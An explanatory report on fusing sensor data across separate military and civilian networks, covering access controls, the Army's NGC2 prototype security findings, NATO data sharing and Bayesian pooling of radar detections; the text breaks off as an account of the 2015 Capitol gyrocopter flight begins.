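# Machine-speed sensor fusion across separate networks and the security of automated sensemaking

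## Combined sensor pictures and why sensors sit on separate networks

Sensor fusion combines reports from several sensors into one estimate of what is there, where it is and what it is doing. Air traffic controllers, coast guards, makers of driverless cars and armed forces all depend on it. It produces a combined picture, a shared display or dataset of objects with their positions and identities, which soldiers usually call a common operating picture. In the next stage, automated sensemaking, software interprets the picture to work out what an object is, what is unusual about it and what may happen next. Both stages depend on reports from many sensors, but most sensors report only to a network owned by whoever bought them.

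### One aircraft, three owners

Suppose an airliner is 40 km from a coastal city, and three sensors detect it. They are the aviation authority's radar, a camera on a mast at the port and a transponder receiver maintained by an airline. A sensor is a device that measures something in the world and reports the measurement, and each of these three measures something different.

The radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes, which measures distance well and direction less well. Suppose it measures distance to within 30 m and bearing to within 0.2 degrees, which at 40 km is a sideways uncertainty of about 140 m. The camera doesn't measure distance, but it measures bearing to within perhaps 0.01 degrees, or 7 m at that range, and its image shows two engines and a tail. The receiver picks up a radio message in which the aircraft broadcasts its identity, position and altitude. The message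 is precise, but its reliability depends on the equipment that sent it.

A detection is a single report that something may be present. Software combines successive detections into a track, a running estimate of one object's position and motion. As long as the three owners don't share their reports, the airliner appears in three separate records. One has its distance but no name, another has its shape but no distance, and the third has a name that nobody has checked.

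Fusion begins with association, which means deciding which reports refer to the same object. The software can then take the distance from the radar and the bearing from the camera, which shrinks the area where the aircraft might be from about 30 by 140 m to about 30 by 7 m. The transponder message supplies the name. Fusion can also reveal errors. If the broadcast position is 3 km from the radar echo, one of the two is wrong, and only someone who has both can notice. But if association goes wrong and the software attaches one aircraft's transponder message to another aircraft's echo, everyone who looks at the shared display sees the same wrong name.

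### Levels of fusion

Engineers usually sort this work into levels. The scheme goes back to a Pentagon research panel of the 1980s, the Joint Directors of Laboratories, and others have revised it since. In plain words, and with a second aircraft behind the first, the levels look like this:

| Level | Question | In the airliner scene |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Is there anything in the raw measurement? | The radar's processor separates the echo from noise and from reflections off the waves |
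| Object | What is it, where is it and how is it moving? | Software joins the three reports into one track with a name and a type |
| Situation | How do the objects relate to each other and to their surroundings? | A second aircraft is 12 km behind on the same approach, closing at 36 metres per second |
| Threat | What may happen next, and how bad would it be? | In about three minutes the gap will fall below three nautical miles (5.6 km) |

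Errors at the lower levels carry into the levels above. If the processor discards a weak echo as noise, the track may never start, and reasoning about the situation will not recover the missed aircraft. Automated sensemaking is also harder to test than tracking because it works mostly at the upper levels. A test team can compare an estimated position with the aircraft's own satellite-navigation log, but it has no comparable record of what a pilot intends.

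### Why silos exist

A silo is a network or database whose contents do not reach the outside people or systems that need them. Many silos began with purchasing. Each US military service traditionally developed its own command network, which could not interface with the others, according to the Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025). *Defense Command and Control* (2025), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, adds that buyers largely put the performance of the individual system ahead of its connections to others. They have an incentive to do so because an officer who buys a radar is accountable for its range and reliability, while a link that mainly helps another service comes out of the same budget.

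The systems also use incompatible message formats. One system stores a position as latitude and longitude, and another as distance and bearing from its own antenna. A third rounds its times to the nearest second, and an airliner can travel more than 200 m in that time. Contractors' proprietary designs make translation harder. GAO singled out application programming interfaces, which let one program draw data from another. The Pentagon itself reported that the interfaces in use were non-standard in ways that limit compatibility. Analysts therefore have to read several displays and type what they find into yet another system, which GAO calls "swivel chair" work.

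Secrecy also creates silos. Governments keep data of different classification levels on separate networks so that people cleared for one level cannot browse the level above. Live data on the locations of friendly and enemy forces tends to be highly classified, partly because it can reveal how it was collected. Some data also carries labels that exclude foreigners, such as the American label NOFORN. Officials told GAO that a secret database critical to cooperation between the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom carries this label, so two of the three partners cannot read it. The military departments can classify their own data but do not have the same authority to move data between levels, and officials blamed this for some of the longest delays in sharing.

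Privacy law can have the same effect on civilian sensors. The port's camera also films dock workers and number plates. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that gathers personal data for one purpose needs a legal ground to reuse it for an incompatible one, so a European port would need such a ground before streaming that footage to another agency.

National ownership adds a barrier that no single government can remove. Combatant command officials told GAO that even if the United States has separate data-sharing agreements with Australia and Japan, the two countries cannot join the same data-sharing network unless they also have an agreement with each other.

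Some owners separate networks for security. An intruder who breaks into the port's cameras cannot reach the radar from there if no cable or software link connects them. Mills and Rosario (2026), in *Connecting the battlefield*, an article for the US Army's systems engineering command, acknowledge that linking everything "creates a vast attack surface", meaning many more points at which an intruder can get in. Separation also keeps evidence independent. When a radar and a camera agree about an aircraft, their agreement is much stronger evidence if they are on unconnected networks than if one intruder can alter both.

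Separate purchasing and incompatible formats keep sensor networks apart without protecting anyone, and better contracts and translation software can remove these barriers. Privacy law, national control and deliberate separation protect citizens, allies and the security of the system, so removing them to get a fuller picture sacrifices some of that protection. Secrecy protects sources whose exposure could get people killed, but GAO also found that overly restrictive classification was a significant hindrance. Classification labels are hard to change even when officials agree that sharing would serve the national interest.

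Protected networks still need a controlled way to share data. The Pentagon plans to change how it provides this by moving from what DoD OIG calls network-centric security, which guards a network's boundary, to data-centric security, which attaches labels and access rules to each piece of data wherever it goes. In July 2025 the inspector general found that the Pentagon was making progress, that its links to allies were still separate networks, and that the new approach might not comply with existing rules on sharing information with foreign partners.

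### The time budget

Delay matters because objects keep moving. A missile that flies at 250 metres per second and first shows up on radar at 25 km arrives in 100 seconds. In that time, the defenders have to detect the missile, track it, tell others, identify it, decide what to do and do it.

Suppose the radar turns once every four seconds and the software requires three detections before it accepts a track. That takes the first eight of the 100 seconds, counting from the first detection. Suppose also that the defenders must hit the missile at least 5 km out, a point it reaches after 80 seconds, and that their interceptor averages 500 metres per second. The interceptor needs 10 seconds to get there, so it must launch by second 70. That leaves 62 seconds to share the track, identify the missile and make a decision. If an analyst takes 45 of those seconds to copy the track from one screen to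 another, 17 remain, and the position on the second screen is more than 11 km out of date.

A sensor on someone else's network can give the defenders more time. If another service's radar further along the missile's path detects it at 50 km, the time available doubles to 200 seconds, provided the report crosses between the networks quickly. A report that takes 90 seconds to cross arrives only 10 seconds before the defenders' own radar would have detected the missile.

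Machine speed means processing so fast that no person can examine each step before the next one follows. Ordinary tracking already works this way. A radar that updates 200 objects every four seconds produces 50 updates a second, so people can only set the rules beforehand and look at the results. There is now pressure to speed up decisions that people used to make one at a time. Officials of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps told GAO that their targeting team had processed 55 targets a day in support of one operation, and that they believed advanced AI tools could raise the number to 5,000. Working around the clock, 55 targets a day is one every 26 minutes, and 5,000 is one every 17 seconds. At the higher rate, twenty analysts working in parallel would have just under six minutes for each target. The 5,000 figure is an unmeasured hope, but it gives an idea of how little human examination the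 planners have in mind.

### The Pentagon's effort to link its sensors

The largest attempt to join military silos is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. "Joint" refers to the American services and "combined" to allies, while command and control is a commander's direction of their forces. The Pentagon set out the goals in 2019, formed a team in 2020 to coordinate the work, and added the allies in 2023. CJADC2 is a concept meant to guide many purchases, not a single system. Its early slogan was to connect every sensor to every shooter, but a senior Air Force official told GAO that this idea is now largely seen as unrealistic and unhelpful. In October 2024 the team narrowed CJADC2 to 12 functions, including the persistent tracking of targets across domains and time.

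GAO found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide spending on CJADC2 or measure its progress, although the department had asked for more than $1.4 billion for the work in fiscal 2025. Officials at several combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as transport, could not explain how their projects fitted into CJADC2.

GAO's auditors gave examples of these parallel projects from eight of the eleven combatant commands, as well as the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, the Missile Defense Agency and the intelligence agencies. Central Command and European Command each had their own environment for sharing data with allies. Some duplication is reasonable when regions differ, but GAO could not establish how far any of these projects contributed to the common goal. It warned that without clear direction, the result would come much more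 slowly and inefficiently, "if at all".

Lessons also spread poorly between units. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had run 12 experiments, roughly one every three months, on live operational networks. Central Command reported that techniques from one of them had increased tenfold the number of targets it could identify and act on in a day, though this figure does not measure how many of the identifications were right. The XVIII Airborne Corps ran a similar series and made 62 software updates in ten months of a deployment. But nobody had shared the methods widely or written them down as guidelines, so other units risked solving the same problems again.

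GAO recommended a framework, a way to share lessons, and a plan for addressing the obstacles, such as classification, that the CJADC2 team considered outside its responsibility. The Pentagon agreed with the last two recommendations and partly agreed with the first, citing a portfolio review process that was not yet fully in place.

Funding has changed most since then. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) reports that the budget line for joint command software grew from about $103 million in fiscal 2025 to $240 million in 2026, with more than $2 billion requested for 2027. The stated aim is to replace "fragmented deployments" with one set of tools for the whole force. Most of the new money would buy wider access to the Maven Smart System, Palantir's data-fusion and targeting platform. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a program of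 record, a formal acquisition programme with stable funding, by the end of September. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the system had more than 100,000 users, twice as many as in January. According to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief credited it with replacing "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems.

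The underlying networks are also due to merge. Harper (2026) reported in *DISA issues additional notice to industry for massive migration of combatant commands* that the commands' everyday unclassified and secret systems are to move to a single network, DoDNet, by the end of fiscal 2028. The Army is building its own common data layer, but GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) found no detailed fielding schedule or lifetime cost estimate for it.

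These measures address some of the parallel projects, and the budget documents promise testing standards and clear accountability. But licences for one product do not reclassify a database or produce an agreement between two allies. They also add to a concern that officials raised with GAO in 2025, that the Pentagon could become dependent on a single vendor. There is also little evidence of progress. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official, when asked in August 2026 how far integration across the commands had progressed, did not give a direct answer. GAO's undated status page lists all three recommendations as open.

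The office that co-leads CJADC2 became the Super Intelligence Office in November, and existing programmes continue under the new name, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Experts have since urged the Pentagon to tell the public more about the office, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).

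Anyone building a combined sensor picture, whether for an army or a port, must follow roughly the same sequence of steps. The networks first need connections that still control who can read what, and each owner must choose whether to share raw measurements, detections or finished tracks. Software then matches the reports to objects and combines them, identifies each object, and compares stored records with present conditions. These steps produce the picture that machine learning interprets and people review. Securing it requires detecting false sensor data and protecting the learning systems from manipulation, and the whole system needs testing before anyone relies on it.

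## Connecting the networks while controlling access

Engineers join separate systems in three main ways. They can write a translator for each pair of systems. They can build a common data layer, which is shared software that converts data from many systems into one form and controls who may use it. Or they can leave the data in its owners' systems and let users query all of those systems at once, which is called federated querying. The choice affects how fast a report crosses between networks, how much radio capacity it uses and how much an intruder gains by breaking in.

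### Three designs and their costs

The drawback of translators is that each pair of systems needs its own. Connecting n systems takes n(n − 1)/2 translators, so 12 systems need 66. With a common layer, each system needs one connection, so 12 systems need 12. Adding a thirteenth system takes 12 more translators, but only one more connection to a common layer.

Twelve is a realistic figure. Ron Fehlen, a vice president at Lockheed Martin, which sells translation software, said that most American defence systems use "about a dozen" software languages, according to The Watch's *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026). But 66 is an upper limit, since many pairs have no data to exchange. If only ten pairs do, ten translators may well cost less than a shared layer that somebody has to design, host and defend.

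Specialists in the US Army's airspace cells sit together but still work on separate machines. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, said at a briefing transcribed in the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025) that each has "a box, that talks to another box", and that sometimes only one person knows how to operate a particular machine.

Delay depends on the route a message takes. A direct translator converts it once. Without one, the message goes through a third system and loses any information that system's format can't hold. A common layer converts each message twice, on the way in and on the way out, and the message also has to travel to wherever the layer runs. If that is a distant data centre and the link fails, a radar can lose contact with a missile battery in the next field. Designers therefore put copies of the layer close to its users.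 In the Army's new prototype, Ellis's armoured vehicle carried a "hub" that runs applications locally when outside links are poor, as Bailey and Walker (2026) describe in *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*.

A complete answer to a federated query takes as long as the slowest owner takes to reply. A question and its reply through a satellite in high orbit take about half a second, in which a missile at 250 metres per second covers 125 metres. Even if each of 11 owners is reachable 99% of the time, all 11 will be reachable at once only about 90% of the time, assuming their outages are independent. The display has to show which owners did not answer, because otherwise a user could take a broken link to mean that the sky is empty.

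Bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second, matters most for sensors that report by radio. Suppose a radar produces 50 updates a second of 200 bytes each, or 80 kilobits a second. To feed 11 other systems, the owner has to send 11 copies, or 880 kilobits a second. With a common layer, the owner sends one copy and the layer makes the rest. With federated queries, the owner sends data only when someone asks for it, and an answer about one aircraft is just 200 bytes. But a user who wants the whole live picture has to keep asking, and the answers add up to the same 80 kilobits a second, plus the queries. Federated queries are therefore better for searching stored records, for example to find out whether anyone has seen a certain ship this month, than for following live tracks.

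The designs compare as follows:

| | Pairwise translators | Common data layer | Federated queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections for 12 systems | Up to 66 | 12 | 12, to a query service |
| Delay | One conversion, or more through a third system | Two conversions and a trip to the layer | The time the slowest owner takes |
| Data that leaves the owner | One copy per recipient | One copy | Answers only |
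| Control | The owner agrees to each link | The owner sets rules and the layer's operator enforces them | The owner can refuse each question |
| What an intruder gains by taking over the connecting software | Traffic between two systems | Everything the layer holds or can unlock | Whatever the owners will answer, until they cut the service off |

### The controls, step by step

Suppose an air force radar on a secret network is tracking an airliner, and a port authority on an unclassified network needs the track. The track has to pass through a guard, a computer that is the only path between two networks of different secrecy levels. The guard accepts messages in a fixed format, perhaps a track number, time, position and altitude, and rejects everything else. It checks that the label on the track permits release. It can also remove the radar's name and round the position to the nearest 100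 m, so that the port authority can't work out how accurate the radar is.

A guard can do all this in milliseconds because every field has a known range. Photographs and free text can hide a secret in many ways, so a person usually has to review them, which may take minutes or hours. Traffic from the port to the air force is less likely to leak secrets but could contain malicious code. Engineers can install a data diode there, which is hardware that lets data travel only one way. Even if malicious code gets in, it cannot send anything back out by the same route.

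Within each network, each item of data carries access rules that determine who can open it. Under role-based access control, permission comes with a job, so every air defence officer can open air tracks. Attribute-based access control compares facts about the user, the data and the situation at each request. If a track's label reads "secret, releasable to Australia, air defence only", an Australian officer with the right clearance can open it in an air defence application but not in a targeting one. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the US Army's networks, named attribute-based control as a goal in GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. He said the Army still had to work out how to tag and label its data for it.

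Fusion makes labelling harder. If software combines a releasable radar report with one from a source that no foreigner may see, the combined track normally takes the stricter label. An ally can then lose sight of an aircraft that its own radar helped to locate. One remedy is to compute two tracks, one from all the reports and one from the releasable reports alone. The partners will then see slightly different positions for the same aircraft and need to know why.

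An activity log records who requested what, when, and what the system returned. It must be stored where neither users nor ordinary administrators can edit it. If a clerk's account normally opens 200 tracks a day in one district and suddenly requests 40,000 from across the country, the log can trigger an alarm. After a theft, investigators can use the log to identify what the thief took, instead of having to assume the loss of everything the account could access.

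Software needs checking, as people do, because every application on a shared layer can read data there and perhaps write it. A flaw in a supply-planning tool can therefore endanger the air picture. Reviewers scan each application's code for vulnerabilities, list the outside components it contains and run the application on an isolated copy of the network. They then restrict it to the data it needs. Many of the possible weaknesses a scan lists are harmless in context. Each update requires another round of checks.

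The last control protects provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and how people or software have changed it since. The radar uses a secret key to compute a digital signature, a short code that depends on the exact contents of the report. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one digit of the altitude has changed. When a translator converts the report, it signs the new version and adds a fingerprint of the original, so an investigator can trace the report back to the radar. One common kind of signature is 64 bytes long and would add about a third to a 200-byte report, so a busy radar may sign its reports in batches. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key sent the report and that nobody has altered it since, but the report can still be wrong, because the radar also signs reports of false echoes.

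### The Army's prototype and the "very high risk" memo

In July 2025 the US Army agreed to pay a team led by Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, $99.6 million over 11 months for a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2. According to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025), the prototype was meant to combine information from siloed systems so that commanders could make faster and better decisions. The 4th Infantry Division would test it.

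NGC2 has four layers. The transport layer consists of radios and satellite links, and the infrastructure layer consists of computers and storage. The data layer joins data into a common source for the applications, which form the fourth layer and are what soldiers see. Of the roughly $3.3 billion that the Army requested for fiscal 2026, GAO counted only $140 million for data and nearly $3 billion for transport and infrastructure.

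On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that it should be treated as "very high risk". Reuters obtained the memo, and BNN Bloomberg carried the Reuters report as *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*.

Chiulli wrote, "We cannot control who sees what." Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need. dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2* adds that the NGC2 prototype lacked role-based access control. This conflicted with the Pentagon's zero-trust principles, under which a system checks every request, even from users already inside it.

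The prototype also kept no log of what users did, so the Army could not have detected misuse or measured the damage afterwards. It hosted third-party applications that had not gone through the Army's security assessments. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities that reviewers still needed to assess.

These faults are worse in combination. A weak application could let an intruder in, the lack of access rules would let them reach everything else, and the lack of logs would hide the theft. Chiulli warned of "persistent undetectable access" by an adversary. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) quotes another complaint from the memo, about a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

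Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir, which supplies data software for NGC2, said that no vulnerabilities had turned up in its platform. Palantir's statement is compatible with the memo's vulnerability counts, which concern third-party applications, but it does not address the findings about access and logging. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of a process for sorting and fixing vulnerabilities. In early October he told Reuters that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities, and that fixing many of the issues had taken days or weeks, as Stone (2025) reported in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*.

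Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, gave the most specific explanation. In Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025), he said the company had switched on features that its Lattice software already had but the initial prototype lacked. If so, the memo was accurate when Chiulli wrote it. According to dev.ua, Army officials said the fixes had allowed the first exercise to begin on schedule on 15 September, ten days after the memo.

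Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to the memo itself and said that such concerns belonged in a conversation with the right people. A conversation may well get a flaw fixed sooner, but an auditor, or an ally deciding whether to connect, needs a written record to find out what was wrong and whether anyone fixed it.

### What the Army fixed and tested

The best-documented changes concern third-party software. By August 2026, NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Joe Welch, who oversees the Army's command-and-control modernisation, told reporters that each application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the operational environment (Axios, *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it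 while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it. Army Cyber Command ran assessments alongside the tests.

Welch said in November 2025 that the Army could approve new software for its accredited environment in days, a process that had normally taken nearly a year. Automated scanning can explain some of the speedup, but the reviews could also be less thorough, and the shorter time alone does not show whether they are.

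Vendors also changed how soldiers log in. Ellis said that an earlier version made troops type long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves and inside moving vehicles. After commanders complained, the vendors redesigned the process so that soldiers could log in once, with other checks running in the background. The change also improves security, because people find ways around controls that stop them from doing their jobs.

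The field tests have mostly examined whether the network keeps working under stress. In early 2026, a cavalry squadron lost its connection during simulated jamming, and its data feeds to and from the division resumed once the jamming ended, its commander told Defense One (2026). Army evaluators reported that the transport layer was resilient during a January and February event, though the event did not stress it to full capacity. They listed a review of system vulnerabilities among the subjects for later events, according to GAO.

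In May 2026, a red team, a group that plays the enemy, attacked the division's network during the Ivy Mass exercise. Brigadier General Michael Kaloostian had said there would be a "full readout" of how the network performed. Bailey and Walker, who write for the Army, describe cyber and electronic attacks but give no results.

About 10,000 soldiers took part in the largest test, in the Mojave Desert in July. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) reports that hardware overheated, connections failed fairly often and some applications did not show all the data that soldiers needed. Some soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Others kept whiteboard maps as a backup, according to Axios. Ellis called NGC2 "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026).

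Officials have described their response on third-party software in some detail, but the evidence on access and logging consists largely of Luckey's account and the Army's general statement that it had mitigated the problems. The Army could resolve much of the doubt by having a tester with a low clearance try to open a secret file, then publishing whether the system refused and logged the attempt.

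Congress's final defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2026 contained a provision to withhold half of the Army's NGC2 funds until the service supplied more details, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*.

On 22 June 2026, before the desert test, the Army chose Anduril to lead the common data layer for the whole programme. According to the U.S. Army announcement, Anduril's Lattice and Palantir's Foundry will together move data between the field and the cloud. A third company, Raft, supplies registries of available data, translation tools and federation, so the common layer also borrows from the federated design. The Army gave no price, but the award falls under a ten-year agreement with Anduril capped at $20 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline*.

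Lockheed Martin had been testing a different data layer with the 25th Infantry Division and will now help install Anduril's there. Anduril hoped to finish the integration by the end of 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*. A single layer makes it easier for the divisions to share data, but a flaw in it can affect both.

The rollout has begun in parts. In September, III Armored Corps began receiving the transport and infrastructure layers without the data and application layers, while I Corps was due to get all four, beginning with software in October, according to DefenseScoop's *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (2026). Ceder (2026) reported in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* that the Army also awarded nine companies $93.6 million in October to build applications that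 will run on the common layer. The software checks will have to keep pace with the additional third-party code.

### Silos and the spread of a breach

The security argument for silos is that they confine a break-in to one system. Suppose each of 12 separate systems has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year, and that the breaches are independent. There is a 46% chance that at least one system is breached, but only about a 2% chance that three or more are. If all the data is instead in one layer with the same 5% chance and no internal barriers, the average loss is still 5% of the data per year, but a single breach compromises all of it. An army can probably keep fighting after losing a twelfth of its data, but it may not be able to if an intruder steals or secretly alters everything.

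Supporters of shared layers reply that fine-grained access can preserve the barriers between networks and even improve on them. A stolen account in a silo may open everything in that silo. If a shared layer held equal amounts of data from 12 systems, attribute-based rules might let an artillery officer's account open only 1% of it. Someone who stole that account would get about an eighth of what they would get from a silo with no internal barriers. Silos also leak, because people who need data from another network copy it by email or memory stick, and neither the access rules nor the logs cover the copies.

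The reply is convincing for stolen accounts of ordinary users but weaker for attacks on the layer itself, because a stolen administrator account or a flaw in the software that enforces the rules could open all 12 systems' data at once. The September 2025 prototype had joined the data without the barriers, so it had the main weakness of a shared layer without the protection that barriers provide.

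Builders can limit the damage by encrypting different groups' data with different keys and ensuring that no single administrator can both change the access rules and delete the logs. They can also divide the layer into segments that still work when disconnected. Permission to write data should be harder to get than permission to read it, because false entries mislead every user and can poison the data on which models are later trained. A few sensors should stay outside the layer so that operators can check the combined picture against independent data.

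### NATO and data that stays under national control

NATO cannot simply order its members to connect their sensors. Tom Goffus, the alliance's assistant secretary general for operations, said in November 2025 that members already had enough sensors to track many air threats, but that the data sat in incompatible systems. He called for a common data layer in the cloud and said, "This is not a technical problem", according to Inside Defense's *NATO official* (2025). As with translators, a common standard would reduce the number of legal agreements needed. If each of NATO's 32 members needed a separate agreement with every other member, the alliance would need 496. With one set of common rules, each member has to accept only that set.

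On 25 March 2025, NATO finalised its purchase of Maven, the Palantir platform that the Pentagon also uses, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The alliance's version reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and separately received full security accreditation for NATO's classified network, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). Janes reports that the alliance built and deployed more than 50 applications on the platform during 2025.

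A nation that contributes data to Maven can attach conditions to its use. For example, if it provides a commercial satellite image but does not want it used for targeting, a tag in the image's metadata can keep it out of targeting workflows, "so you can't even make the mistake anymore", as an official named Lubecke told AFCEA, a military communications association. This is a stronger safeguard than a written instruction, which everyone has to remember. But the nation still relies on NATO's software to enforce the tag and copy it to anything analysts derive from the image. If an analyst counts the vehicles in the image and enters the number elsewhere without the tag, the restriction no longer applies to that number.

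Nations keep more control if the data stays on their own systems. NATO's wider plan, the Alliance Data Sharing Ecosystem, is a federation of "data lakes", or large stores of varied data, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation. In the strategy behind it, NATO promises that members will retain control over their data, according to Seawaves. In a September 2025 trial off Portugal, the sharing platform gave more than 150 users controlled access to hundreds of data products, the NATO Science & Technology Organization reports. The trial shows that the method can work in a multinational exercise, though an alliance at war would have far more users and an enemy trying to break in.

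Nineteen NATO members have pledged to share data from their surveillance satellites through a "virtual constellation", according to Breaking Defense (2025), so the alliance gets the data while each country keeps ownership of its satellites.

Partners also have to recognise each other's users. Many allies lack the infrastructure to meet the Pentagon's strict identity requirements. FedTech (2025) describes a zero-trust approach in which the system weighs the risk of admitting each user. For instance, it might show an officer with a weaker login an aircraft's position but not the source that located it.

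Agreeing on rules for sharing data can take longer than building the software. By November 2025, NATO had built a cloud for Ukraine's classified battle data, which Ukraine wanted to share with the alliance through a joint training centre in Poland. The last remaining obstacle was agreeing on the policies for sharing it, according to Defense One's *NATO has built a cloud for Ukraine’s classified battle data* (2025).

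## Choosing what each sensor shares

Once two networks are linked, each sensor's owner has to decide what to send over the link. A radar owner has three main options. Raw detections include every echo that stands out from the receiver's noise, whether it comes from an airliner, a flock of birds or a lorry on a nearby road. Filtered detections are the echoes left after software removes those from objects too slow, small or low to be of interest. Finished tracks describe only the objects that the radar's own software has accepted as real.

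### Bandwidth, computing and lost evidence

Suppose a radar turns once every four seconds and picks up 10,000 echoes per turn. Its filters let 1,000 through, and its software maintains 200 tracks from those. Recording a detection's time, distance, bearing and signal strength takes about 40 bytes. A track update takes about 200 bytes because it also includes speed, heading, identity and the likely size of the errors.

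| | Raw detections | Filtered detections | Finished tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent by one radar | 800 kilobits a second | 80 kilobits a second | 27 to 80 kilobits a second |
| Possible pairs between two such radars, per turn | 100 million | 1 million | 40,000 |
| Objects that survive | Faint and slow ones, along with all the clutter | Those that resemble the expected targets | Those that one radar could confirm alone |

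The lower figure for tracks assumes an update every 12 seconds instead of every four. Between updates, a recipient can extend a track along its last known heading. The number of pairs matters because the recipient's software may have to compare each one during association. Comparing only echoes from the same patch of sky reduces the work, but raw detections still take far more computing than tracks.

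Real feeds can be larger than the one in this example. Amit Vij, co-founder of the data company Kinetica, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a single feed for North American air defence can produce 400 to 500 million records a day, or roughly 4,600 to 5,800 a second. An owner could also share the digitised radar signal that the detections come from. At 10 million samples a second and 4 bytes per sample, that would take 320 megabits a second, 400 times as much as the raw detections in the example.

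Tracks take little bandwidth to send, but they hide some errors. Tracking software smooths out the jumps between echoes, so when an aircraft turns sharply, its track may carry straight on for several seconds. Someone with the echoes could notice the turn sooner. Two tracks may also come from the same echoes, and a recipient who has only the tracks can't tell. But raw detections reveal more about the radar, because they show which objects it picks up and which it misses. An enemy could use that to work out the radar's range and blind spots.

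Filters exist because people cannot work with everything a radar picks up. Huerta, then head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told Congress in 2015 that air traffic controllers could not do their jobs with an unfiltered feed (*Flying Under the Radar*). According to the Heritage Foundation (2024), military operators can set a minimum speed at their consoles to remove cars, birds and weather. A filter on one operator's screen hides an echo from that operator but leaves it in the data, while a filter applied before the shared feed removes the echo for everyone who uses that feed.

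### How weak detections add up

Suppose the odds that an intruder is in a certain patch of sky are 1 to 1,000 before any radar has scanned it. A faint aircraft there would produce an echo on 50% of scans, and noise alone would produce one on 10%. An echo therefore favours "present" by 5 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the odds by five for each echo, provided that the chance errors in different scans are independent:

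odds after n echoes = (1/1,000) × 5ⁿ

If one radar gets an echo on each of three scans, the odds that the object is real are 125 to 1,000, or 1 to 8. An owner who shares only objects that are more likely than not to be real will therefore send nothing. If three independent radars each get three echoes, pooling all nine raises the odds to 5⁹ to 1,000, or about 1,950 to 1, so something is almost certainly there. But if each owner applies the cut-off before sharing, no echoes are pooled and the display stays empty.

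Pooling also saves time. A single radar would pass even odds on its fifth scan, while three pooled radars would do so on their second. With a scan every four seconds, that is 12 seconds earlier, and a missile travelling at 250 metres per second covers 3 km in that time.

The example optimistically assumes that every scan produces an echo. A scan without one is also evidence, and with these figures it favours "absent" by 9 to 5. If two of the nine scans are empty, the odds fall to about 24 to 1. A fusion centre that received only the seven echoes would calculate 78 to 1, so owners need to share where and when their radars scanned as well as what they detected.

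A flock of birds causes a more serious error. The 5-to-1 ratio compares an aircraft with noise, but birds reflect radar pulses, and all three radars can detect the same flock. Suppose a flock is 20 times as likely as an intruder to be in that patch, and just as likely to produce an echo if it is there. Each echo raises the odds of both by the same factor relative to noise. After nine echoes, the odds of an intruder are about 1 to 20, and another hundred echoes would not improve them. Software that considers only "intruder" and "noise" would take the same nine echoes and report the birds as an intruder at 1,950 to 1.

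Keeping the radars on separate networks would not prevent this, because they would still detect the same flock. The remedy is a measurement that differs between birds and aircraft. If an aircraft is 200 times as likely as a flock to produce a given camera image, that image raises the odds of an aircraft from 1:20 to 10:1.

Owners can also compromise between sharing raw detections and sharing tracks. They can send finished tracks continuously and keep the raw detections for a few hours in case anyone asks for them. This helps investigators, but if no radar has a track, nobody has a reason to ask. Alternatively, owners can set a lower cut-off for sharing than for display. In the example, a radar that shared any patch with odds better than 1 to 50 would report the intruder after two echoes. Noise produces two echoes in a row in only 1% of patches, compared with 10% for a single echo, so the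 rule would still remove nine-tenths of the noise. Whatever the cut-off, owners should list the active filters in the feed, because recipients may otherwise assume the sky is empty when detections have been filtered out.

### Pathfinder and the gyrocopter

On 15 April 2015 a mail carrier named Hughes took off from Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, in a gyrocopter, a very small aircraft with an unpowered rotor. He flew through the restricted airspace around Washington and landed on the West Lawn of the US Capitol. The FAA learned of the flight at 1:24 pm from a call based on information from the Capitol Police.

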